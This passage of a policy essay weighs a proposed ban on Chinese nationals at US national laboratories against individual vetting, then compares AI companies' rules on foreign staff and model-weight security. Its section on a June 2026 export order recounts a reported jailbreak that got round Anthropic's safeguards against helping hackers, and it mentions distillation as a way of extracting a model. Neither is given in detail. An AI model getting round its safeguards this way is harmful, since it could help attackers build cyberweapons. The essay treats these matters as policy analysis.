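If this is right, better screening has limited value. A background check looks for evidence about the past, but the danger is that the Chinese government will contact a scientist after she has been cleared. An investigator could interview an honest young chemist, read all her papers and correctly approve her, and the laboratory could still lose its data two years later. Supporters of a ban can therefore make their case even if few Chinese scientists are spies, as long as the Chinese government can turn some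 of them into sources whenever it likes and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

Cotton's main complaint was about fairness. He asked the witnesses how many American scientists could visit equivalent laboratories in China and Russia, and suggested that the answer was probably zero. None of them had a figure. When Risch made a similar remark, Richmond, the former under secretary, replied that she had toured Chinese laboratories in 2010, and Risch accepted this as the first case he had come across. Puglisi said that China was also cutting off foreign access to its data and academic papers, and that real collaboration requires both sides to share.

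A lack of reciprocity does not by itself show that visitors do harm. If a Chinese chemist does useful work at Argonne, that work is just as useful when Americans can't work in Beijing's laboratories. But the lack of reciprocity does weaken an old objection to restrictions. In 1999 the presidents of the national academies feared that other countries would retaliate by closing their own laboratories to Americans. China has less scope to retaliate this way if it has already closed most of its laboratories to them.

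The last argument for a bar is that it would shift the burden to those who want to admit a researcher. At present a Chinese researcher gets in unless somebody finds a reason to object. Dabbar, who oversaw the science laboratories in the first Trump administration, wanted to "flip it", so that the answer would be no unless somebody senior was prepared to defend an exception. He argued that decades of Chinese attempts to steal technology justified the change. Each approval may look harmless to the person who grants it, because the benefits are immediate and local while the possible damage is years away in another country. A default of no would correct for that, and exceptions would still let in scientists whom the laboratories badly need.

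The secretary would probably grant few waivers, and the ban would then work much like one without exceptions. Leaving out user facilities, the department counted about 5,300 cases of Chinese access in fiscal 2025, consisting of short visits, research assignments and jobs. To waive the ban for one in ten, the secretary would have to make roughly two certifications every working day, consulting the FBI before each.

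### The Los Alamos Club

Supporters' most worrying evidence comes from a weapons laboratory. Lee told the hearing that China had recruited elite scientists who had built their careers in American laboratories, and that former Energy Department researchers were now helping it develop hypersonic missiles, submarines and warheads that penetrate deep into the earth. Dabbar called these scientists the "Los Alamos Club".

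In a 2022 report, Strider Technologies, a company that searches public records for signs of state-backed recruitment, counted at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and at least one of them had held a high-level clearance.

These cases show that experience gained at an American laboratory can later be used in a Chinese weapons program. They are less clear evidence of theft, because a scientist who moves to another country takes skills and judgment as well as any secrets, and using those skills and that judgment is normally legal. The total also covers more than three decades and includes many short-term researchers, some of whom had probably always planned to go home.

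A nationality ban would have kept out many of these scientists, but not all. The cleared scientist must have been an American at the time, because the government gives clearances only to citizens, and the GATE Act exempts such people. A ban also wouldn't affect Americans with no family ties to China. Richmond told the senators that she had recently received a letter offering her $40,000 for an hour's work in China.

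The evidence also supports the existing ban better than the proposed one. Los Alamos has been largely closed to Chinese citizens since 2025. Supporters of extending the ban to Fermilab or Argonne need to show that similar losses happen at laboratories with little or no weapons work.

Dabbar offered several examples from his time in office, and they vary in how much a ban would have helped:

- Department policy had allowed laboratory researchers to work for China at the same time. The department has since banned its laboratories' staff from foreign talent programs, whatever their nationality.
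- Counterintelligence staff found people at the laboratories who were working for China, including one case that involved joint work on nuclear weapons. A ban might have prevented this, depending on whether those involved were Chinese citizens, which he did not specify.
- A Chinese national used a job at one of the laboratories to move to an important quantum project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in Colorado. A ban would have closed this route.
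- A university project to protect the electric grid from hackers, with department money, had only Chinese nationals as its lead researchers. A ban on entering the laboratories would have had no effect.

Lee added the case of a Berkeley Lab scientist who went to China in 2023 and advised a university there on building an engineering laboratory. That is a problem of travel and outside work, which can happen without anyone entering an American laboratory.

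### The case against

The main objection is that a ban would exclude people who would otherwise spend their careers in the United States. According to Richmond, 88% of students with Chinese citizenship at graduation were still in the country five years later, and 81% were after ten years. These figures are hard to reconcile with Risch's belief that Chinese scientists cannot stay because of what would happen to their families, though some surely do face such threats.

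The GATE Act's ban exempts permanent residents, but a Chinese student normally becomes one only after finishing a degree and finding an employer, and the wait can last years. Until then, the student could not take a postdoctoral job at a laboratory or use an X-ray source there for a thesis. The ban would turn away all such graduates to keep out the roughly 20% who would later leave the United States.

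Richmond's figures describe all graduates, though, not visitors to the laboratories. A professor on a six-month leave from a Chinese university is much more likely to go home than someone who has just finished a doctorate at Princeton. The figures also describe people who graduated at least five or ten years earlier, when relations between the two countries were better. A ban limited to people employed by Chinese institutions would lose fewer future Americans than one based on citizenship, and would more closely target the group that most worries supporters.

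Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico said that immigrants won 36% of the Nobel prizes that Americans received in chemistry, medicine and physics between 1901 and 2023, and that they founded or cofounded nearly half of the country's top startups. These figures don't bear directly on a ban that exempts permanent residents and citizens. They matter only to the extent that people first come as foreign students or researchers and settle later, as many do.

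Senator Angus King of Maine asked most directly whether a total ban would deprive the country of scientific breakthroughs. Dabbar recommended a ban with waivers. His proposal relies on whoever decides on the waivers to recognize from an application which work will lead to a breakthrough. Richmond offered to send the committee many examples of valuable work by Chinese citizens at the laboratories.

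Her other concern was research meant for publication. In fields such as lasers, researchers in different countries already collaborate and publish the results in journals. If a laboratory excludes one of them, the same paper may come out a little later with fewer authors, and people in China can still read it. She also pointed out that the laboratories already screen their visitors.

Heinrich objected that none of the witnesses currently worked for the department or a laboratory, and that the committee had normally discussed these matters behind closed doors. He thought some of the written testimony could not properly be answered in public. He also wanted the department to explain how it was carrying out the 2025 ban before Congress wrote another. His complaint is fair, since almost all the evidence is secondhand or secret. But it can also be used to justify putting off a decision indefinitely,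 because the most relevant facts may stay secret for decades.

Puglisi agreed with the supporters about nearly every part of the threat, but she told the senators that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only benefit China. China would keep taking what it wants if Americans ignored the problem, and the United States would lose the contributions of foreign-born scientists if it shut everybody out. She also wanted the government to protect the rights of people of Chinese descent in the United States. She proposed a national center to gather open information about foreign institutions, and a kind of pre-check that would give faster approval to researchers who accept clear rules. Her plan would make screening more consistent, but it wouldn't stop coercion that begins after a researcher arrives.

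### Where do the two sides really disagree?

Both sides accept that China tries to acquire American technology and that some Chinese researchers are very valuable. They differ over a few quantities, which a simple model can separate. Suppose that a typical researcher brings the country a benefit *B*. Let *p* be the chance that the researcher would pass on something damaging if nobody checked, and *H* the harm if that happened. Screening prevents a fraction *d* of these losses. Of the rest, a fraction *r* would happen even with a ban, because the researcher or the Chinese government would get the same knowledge somewhere else. A ban is then worthwhile if

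*p* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *r*) × *H* > *B*

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $50 million loss, and *d* and *r* are both one half. The left side is then $125,000. If the researcher's work is worth $100,000, the ban is slightly better. But if three-quarters of the losses would happen elsewhere anyway, the left side falls to $62,500 and the ban does more harm than good. These numbers are invented. Moderate changes in quantities nobody has measured can reverse the answer, so reasonable people can draw opposite conclusions from the same hearing.

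All three witnesses thought the danger extended to unclassified work. Dabbar gave the example of perovskites, materials that may make solar panels thinner. The Colorado laboratory studies them, and he was certain China was trying to steal them. He also listed technologies that he said China had already taken. The only sources he named were the company Westinghouse, for nuclear power, and patents from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for a type of battery. These losses are serious if he is right, but neither source is a national laboratory.

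No witness estimated what the laboratories had lost. The harm is probably concentrated in a few fields, such as the high-risk ones Richmond named. Congress could therefore pass a narrower ban that keeps nationals of the four countries out of those fields at every laboratory but leaves astronomy and particle physics open to them. The department's 2026 order already does part of this by sending requests on restricted topics to an under secretary, though it exempts people who come only to use the big machines at the open-science laboratories. Ending that exemption for a short list of subjects would do less damage than a general ban, if officials could agree on the list and keep it short.

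Dabbar's account can support either side of the debate over whether individual vetting works. His staff discovered people who were secretly working for China, which shows that careful scrutiny can succeed. But they discovered some of them after the laboratories had hired them, and in the quantum case after the person had moved to another agency. Earlier audits found that the department's screening improved a great deal between the 1980s and 2019, but they measured whether staff completed the checks, not whether the checks caught anyone.

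In 2018 Congress sought better evidence. It ordered a two-year trial in which the Energy Department would run its own background reviews alongside those of the FBI and the intelligence agencies, and required the department to compare how effective and how quick each kind was. The results don't seem to be public. They would be useful, although the comparison couldn't identify spies that both kinds of review missed.

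Coercion is harder still to study. In the spoken testimony, no witness described a laboratory researcher who came with honest intentions and later gave in to pressure. Such cases may well exist, since the people involved have strong reasons to keep quiet. But the claim that vetting cannot work depends heavily on how common such cases are. If most of the researchers who pass on technology had undisclosed ties to a military institute or a talent program from the start, better vetting could stop many of them.

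Researchers barred from the laboratories might move to universities, which King thought might already be a greater risk than the laboratories because they have no counterintelligence officers or comparable security staff. A Chinese chemist who can't work at Argonne might study the same battery at a nearby university. The research would stay in the United States, but with less protection. The Energy Department also funds some university projects, so the technology might not be very different.

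Others would go to allied countries. Dabbar told the hearing that Chinese researchers had gone to a laboratory in Germany to acquire accelerator technology that an American laboratory had invented and shared. He wanted allies to adopt American standards if they wished to keep working with the department. Without those standards, researchers barred from American laboratories could still acquire American technology through allied ones.

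Some of those barred would go back to China. Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana recalled reading about a brilliant scientist who lost his clearance in the middle of the last century and went on to help start China's missile program. He must have meant Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer at the California Institute of Technology. Officials revoked Qian's clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties, kept him in the country for five years and then let him leave for China. Opponents of restrictions have cited his case for decades. It is a single case from a time when very few people knew how to build a long-range rocket, and China now trains large numbers of engineers at home. Still, it shows that a rule meant to keep knowledge from a rival can lead an expert to take that knowledge there.

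### What have the existing bans done?

The ban at the weapons laboratories has been in force for more than a year and a half, but nobody seems to have published how many people lost access, how many waivers the secretary granted or which projects suffered. At the February 2025 hearing, Richmond said that the laboratory directors had accepted the ban and would be ready on time. She then mentioned a concern that "close to a thousand or something like that" would have to go. It isn't clear whether she meant people affected by the ban or the layoffs that the senators had just been discussing, so the figure is of little use.

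The department's data on Chinese access don't settle the matter either. The fiscal 2025 totals cover about six months before the ban and six months after it, and the senators released a breakdown by type of access, not by laboratory.

Other science agencies have tightened their rules. Since 2011 Congress has restricted NASA's direct cooperation with the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and in September 2025 the agency shut Chinese nationals with US visas out of its buildings and networks. The National Science Foundation's July 2026 plan targets flagged foreign organizations instead of individuals. That approach lets a Chinese student at an American university continue while cutting off a project with a Chinese military institute. It depends on an up-to-date list of flagged organizations, and it would miss a researcher who hides a connection to one of them.

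The Energy Department's laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge both have neutron sources that outside scientists use for open research, but the 2025 ban applies only to the one at Los Alamos. If the department published the number of proposals, the makeup of the teams and the resulting papers for each source before and after April 2025, researchers could compare the two and see whether the ban had driven good research away. The ban's benefit would be much harder to observe, because there would be no record of the thefts it prevented.

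## Do AI companies face the same choice?

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic came under a stricter rule on foreign nationals than any Congress had imposed on the laboratories. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Only selected organizations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same system with some safeguards lifted. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use either model.

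According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

The laboratories ask for the citizenship of everyone who applies for a badge or an account, so Los Alamos could withdraw access from citizens of four countries without affecting its other users. Anthropic had offered Fable to hundreds of millions of people without recording their nationality, so a rule about foreigners cut off Americans too. The rule also took effect the day it was issued, whereas the weapons laboratories had almost four months to prepare for their ban.

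### Eighteen days in June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that the models might reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Officials believed someone had found a way around ("jailbreak") the safeguards that stop Fable from helping hackers.

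The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), recounts the government's case as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described it. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and could also be found by other companies' public models.

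The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 it let more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The restrictions on Fable stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could legally use Mythos but not Fable, the version with more safeguards.

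On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fortune (2026) reported that Fable was available worldwide again. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

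Officials worried about the jailbreak and, as Semafor reported, about partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. None of the reasons they gave in public concerned an Anthropic employee. A rule about particular organizations could have dealt with the worry about partners. But anyone who knew the jailbreak could have used it, including an American criminal.

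### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explained that the department has often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The department had never used one to cut off every foreign national in the world.

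The part of the order that affected people in the United States relied on the deemed-export rule. Under that rule, an engineer in Texas who shows controlled source code to an Indian colleague is exporting it to India. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the regulation, which goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a Canadian citizen born in Beijing counts as Canadian. The Energy Department's order on foreign visitors would treat the same person as Chinese, and unlike the export rules, it does not exempt US permanent residents.

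Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described the two legal powers Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers had several objections.

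The most obvious problem was that the second power concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians and Kenyans. The letter also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

A deeper objection was that using a model may not be an export at all. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer but not the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let them run a copy. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the software itself is not transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the department power over remote access. The bill was awaiting action in a Senate committee when Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*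 described it. It would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

One of the government's two possible answers was that access to a model gradually gives away the technology, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the replies, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review compared this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. If that laborious process doesn't count as releasing the technology, distillation probably shouldn't either.

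The other answer is that some of the model's replies are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information needed to make or use a controlled item such as a hacking tool. Rozenshtein found this arguable. But this argument would justify a control on dangerous replies more easily than a ban on all use, unless the filters that block such replies don't work. The factual dispute between Anthropic and the government was over whether the filters worked.

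The legal case is much stronger for the weights, which are plainly technology. But they stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would affect hardly anyone except the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Four House members, two from each party, also asked whether the department had notified the public and consulted other agencies, as the 2018 act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the department's letters of this kind didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

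One customer, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, employed Canadian programmers in Canada who lost access to Fable under the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company sued on June 23, calling the damage to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and arguing, among other things, that the order went beyond the export control act. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little to set aside. No court seems to have ruled on whether the order was legal, so the department could issue a similar order again.

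### Checking people by what they can reach

Chipmakers, aircraft manufacturers and universities have worked under the deemed-export rule for decades. They usually comply through a technology control plan, a written procedure for deciding which foreign nationals may access which controlled information, and under what safeguards. The Commerce Department expects the plan to cover physical and computer security, screening, training and self-evaluation, and expects senior managers to commit to it.

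Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published by Just Security in July 2026, proposed adapting these plans to AI companies. This raises a new difficulty. An aircraft company keeps its controlled information in files and can record who opens them, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon, for example, may receive such information. Khawam and Schnabel therefore wanted companies to record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

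The amount of vetting would depend on the damage an employee could do.

| What the employee can reach | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Nothing sensitive, as with most staff | Legal status, and a search of government lists of restricted people |
| Unreleased models, or tests of weapons and hacking abilities | A deeper review of contacts with certain foreign countries |
| Raw model weights, or the power to disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, a review modeled on the one for security clearances, and continued checks during employment |

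Suppose an AI company employs three foreign engineers. The first writes billing software, so the company confirms her legal status and that she is not on any screening list, and checks nothing further. The second tests whether unreleased models can break into computers, so the company asks him about regular travel to certain countries, business or financial ties there, and continuing contact with their nationals or agents. The third can copy model weights to another machine, so the company also considers whether a foreign government could influence her and whether money troubles might tempt her, and it keeps checking after she is hired.

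The list of contacts comes from American arms export rules, under which nationality alone does not rule a person out of certain transfers. Starting from a person's contacts is fairer than starting from their passport, but it may make little difference in practice. A Chinese engineer who calls her parents every week and flies home each New Year meets the test for both regular travel and continuing contact. A company that applied the test strictly would flag most of its Chinese staff.

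Chinese nationals also face a legal barrier that vetting can't remove. For some controlled technology, an employer can rely on standing exceptions for nationals of partner countries, but none covers China. The company must apply for a license for each Chinese employee and keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. If the information falls under the arms export rules, the government's policy is to refuse the license. A company can't always know in advance which rules a model's answer will fall under. Khawam and Schnabel therefore expected that it would have to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons-related tests of the model, though those employees could still work on it in other ways.

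The Energy Department combines the same considerations in a different order, looking first at a visitor's nationality and then at the subject. Under the proposal for AI companies, a person's access would determine how much vetting they get, and their contacts would mostly decide the result. The department could probably adopt parts of this approach.

### Privacy law in California

Most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the law gives job applicants rights that fit ordinary jobs better than counterintelligence screening. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell the person in writing what the investigation covers, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report.

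Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all. An investigator who suspects an applicant is working for a foreign intelligence service doesn't want to send that applicant the evidence.

The federal government has offered a way around this. About a week before the order to Anthropic, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models. That help could include "personnel vetting." Khawam and Schnabel imagined the government keeping the sensitive information and telling the company only whether it recommended giving someone access. Congress could also override the state's disclosure rules for a small number of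 sensitive jobs.

Either approach has a drawback that the article doesn't discuss. People who have the right to see a report can correct mistakes in it, such as confusing two engineers with the same common surname, but someone who loses a job because of a secret recommendation can't. The government's recommendation would also rely on the same incomplete files as the laboratories' background checks.

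### How much do the companies depend on foreigners?

The best-known figure comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That includes naturalized citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad, so it is not the share who are foreign nationals, though it is often taken to be. The order to Anthropic would not have applied to any of those groups, so the share it would have affected is certainly lower. Nobody has published that share.

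Newer figures count researchers by where they studied. Khawam and Schnabel cited MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, which found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. It also found that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. If both percentages describe the same group, more than a quarter of the researchers at these conferences studied in China and work in America, though many of them are at universities.

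The companies that build the most advanced AI don't publish the nationality of their staff. The Energy Department counts Chinese nationals at the national laboratories, so the public knows more about their presence there than at the companies.

China is also the main place where researchers turned away by America might go, and its government actively recruits them. The laboratories face the same problem, but AI companies may feel it sooner. A physicist who can't use a neutron source in New Mexico may need years to find or build another, while a Chinese company with the large amount of computing power an AI researcher needs can put that person to work within weeks.

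### The argument for keeping foreign nationals out

Some people think graded vetting is far too weak. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the leading companies would soon hold some of the country's most important defense secrets with the security of ordinary start-ups. He wanted extreme vetting with security clearances, constant monitoring, and strict limits on who knows what. Because foreign nationals can't get clearances, his plan would remove most of them from the secret work, regardless of their records.

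The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that members of the Trump administration had suggested a similar restriction, which would bar foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models. Objections from the industry kept the idea out of the president's June 2026 executive order on AI. On the day the government lifted the controls on Anthropic, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If he is right, there seems to be little reason to let people who could never work on a warhead copy the models' weights.

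The argument about coercion also applies to AI companies' Chinese staff. Continued checks would help only if someone under pressure showed some sign of it.

The case for exclusion is strongest for model weights. A visitor turned away from a laboratory may learn much the same thing in Germany, but nobody outside the company has a copy of an unreleased model. A single theft could also give away the product of months of very expensive training. Since only a few employees need to handle the weights, a company could reserve those jobs for citizens and permanent residents without losing most of its foreign researchers. It would lose more if the rule excluded the person who knew the system best.

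The case for restricting foreign staff is much weaker for ordinary use of a released model, because a foreign engineer at Anthropic learns little from chatting with Fable that a customer could not. The June order treated ordinary use the same as other access.

### What have insiders taken?

The clearest case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses in its AI data centers. He copied files and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year from May 2022. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

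A ban on Chinese nationals without permanent residence might have kept him out, depending on his immigration status. A check at hiring would probably have found nothing, because a Chinese company offered him a senior post about three years after he was hired, in June 2022. Prosecutors said he had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China, so the entry records showed him at work. Better monitoring of outgoing files might have caught him in the first weeks, whatever his nationality.

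Under the graded proposal, much would depend on how a company classified his job. He did not need model weights to do serious harm, and the company might easily put someone who works on data centers in the group that is only checked against government lists. To avoid this, it would have to treat its computer designs as sensitive too.

Secrets also go to domestic rivals. Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer, left Google's self-driving car project in 2016, and Uber soon bought the company he founded. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google, and President Trump pardoned him the following January. A rule about nationals of rival countries would not have affected him.

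Both convicted men took information they had been trusted with, as did Wen Ho Lee and the contractor's employee at Los Alamos. But two convictions can't show which employees are most dangerous, because companies may settle quietly with a thief or never notice the theft, and the FBI is likely to look harder at a suspect with ties to China than at one leaving for a nearby competitor.

### Secrecy inside the companies

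AI companies once shared research freely among their own staff and published a good deal of it, but they have since become more careful. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a policy of "information tenting", under which employees on a sensitive project may discuss it only with colleagues who have been given access to it. Someone who worked there told the newspaper that at first people had either all the information or none.

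This is the "need to know" rule that Oak Ridge can't apply to its outside users, and it hinders research. An engineer who has already solved a problem may never hear that a team a few desks away is stuck on it. The companies haven't published any measure of this effect. It is probably largest for new ideas, because nobody can tell in advance who needs to know them.

Some of these ideas are also short enough for an employee to memorize and take away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million were a few lines of code. Tents are almost the only measure that would reduce the number of people who could take ideas this way.

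The weights are easier to protect because they are so large. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up two bytes. The file is then two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If the company lets out only 10 megabits per second, a thief needs 1.6 million seconds, which is more than 18 days, and the security staff have that long to notice. (The size and the speed are invented, but the file for a leading model is certainly very large.)

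A supercomputing center for open science can't use this defense, because its users need to take terabytes of results home. An AI company's customers need the model's answers, which are tiny, but not the model itself. This may be the most useful difference between the laboratories and the companies for a security officer.

### Different owners, different levers

| | Open-science laboratories | AI companies |
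|---|---|---|
| Who owns the assets | The government | The company |
| Publication | Expected for most of the work | The company's choice |
| Outside users | Tens of thousands, with their citizenship on file | Up to hundreds of millions, mostly of unknown nationality |
| Main government levers | Contract, fee, choice of contractor | Export licenses, government business, pressure over new releases |
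| Who counts as foreign | Everyone but US citizens | Under export rules, permanent residents are exempt |
| What a thief would most want | Unpublished data and know-how | Weights, training methods, computer designs |

An AI company that keeps its results secret can't claim the export-control exemption for research meant for publication, which usually lets a national laboratory put a Chinese postdoctoral researcher on an open project without a license. The company may therefore need licenses for its own foreign staff if they work with technology on a control list. Model weights are not currently on one, because the Trump administration dropped the Biden administration's January 2025 rule adding them a few months after it was issued.

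AI companies also have a stronger motive than laboratory contractors to protect their secrets. A contractor loses part of its fee if a secret gets out, while an AI company could lose the advantage it spent billions of dollars to gain. But the company will protect its model weights only up to what they are worth to the company itself. If a stolen model helped a foreign army break into American power stations, most of the damage would fall on other people. A company in a close race may also decide that a three-month delay for security is a bigger risk than theft.

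The government can write security rules into a laboratory's contract, and it can replace the contractor while keeping the buildings, staff and secrets. It has no similar contract covering an entire AI company. It can stop buying from one, as the Pentagon did early in 2026 when it blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But the government then loses the use of the models, which stay with the company.

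That leaves export controls, which are quick but blunt. The Energy Department may consult contractors for years before it changes a security order, whereas Anthropic got a letter on a Friday afternoon threatening "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Consultation produces rules that laboratories can accept, but it would have been useless if the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks believed.

The threat remains even though the order is no longer in effect. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the department has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. Under that process, developers may show the government a model up to 30 days before release. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners. It opened the model to the public only after officials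 agreed.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only and that an administration could use it to reward friends and punish critics. The government had still not published its framework when Conner returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Energy Department's orders for the laboratories may be long and sometimes contradictory, but most are public, so contractors can usually read the rules they must follow.

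### Where the two now meet

The laboratories and AI companies are becoming more closely linked. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that combines AI with the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data. By the end of that year the department had signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Their different rules about foreigners could easily conflict in such work. Suppose an AI company sends a Chinese engineer without a green card to adapt a model to a laboratory's computers. At Argonne she could start after a background check, unless her topic was on the restricted list. At Los Alamos she could not enter the non-public areas without a waiver from the energy secretary, even if she had helped build the model. Her employer would have to plan its teams around the strictest site's rules.

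Foreign scientists at the laboratories could also suddenly lose their AI tools. The June order applied to users as well as employees, so neither a German physicist at Fermilab nor a Canadian programmer could use Fable. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned employers to check for indirect access too, since a program that an office uses every day may send queries to a restricted model without anyone noticing. That check would take a long time at a laboratory with thousands of foreign users.

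Under the practical compromise in the June 26 letter, the government approved organizations, and their foreign employees could then use Mythos without separate licenses. In effect, the government trusted each employer to know its own staff, much as the Energy Department lets laboratory directors approve most foreign visitors. Lutnick could remove an organization from the approved list at any time.

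Some proposals in Congress in 2026 would bring the two systems even closer by placing federal evaluators inside AI companies. Like the Energy Department's site offices, these evaluators could trust the company too much, as happened at Y-12, or second-guess its routine decisions. They would need to understand the company's AI systems well enough to challenge the people who built them, and AI companies can pay such experts far more than the government can.
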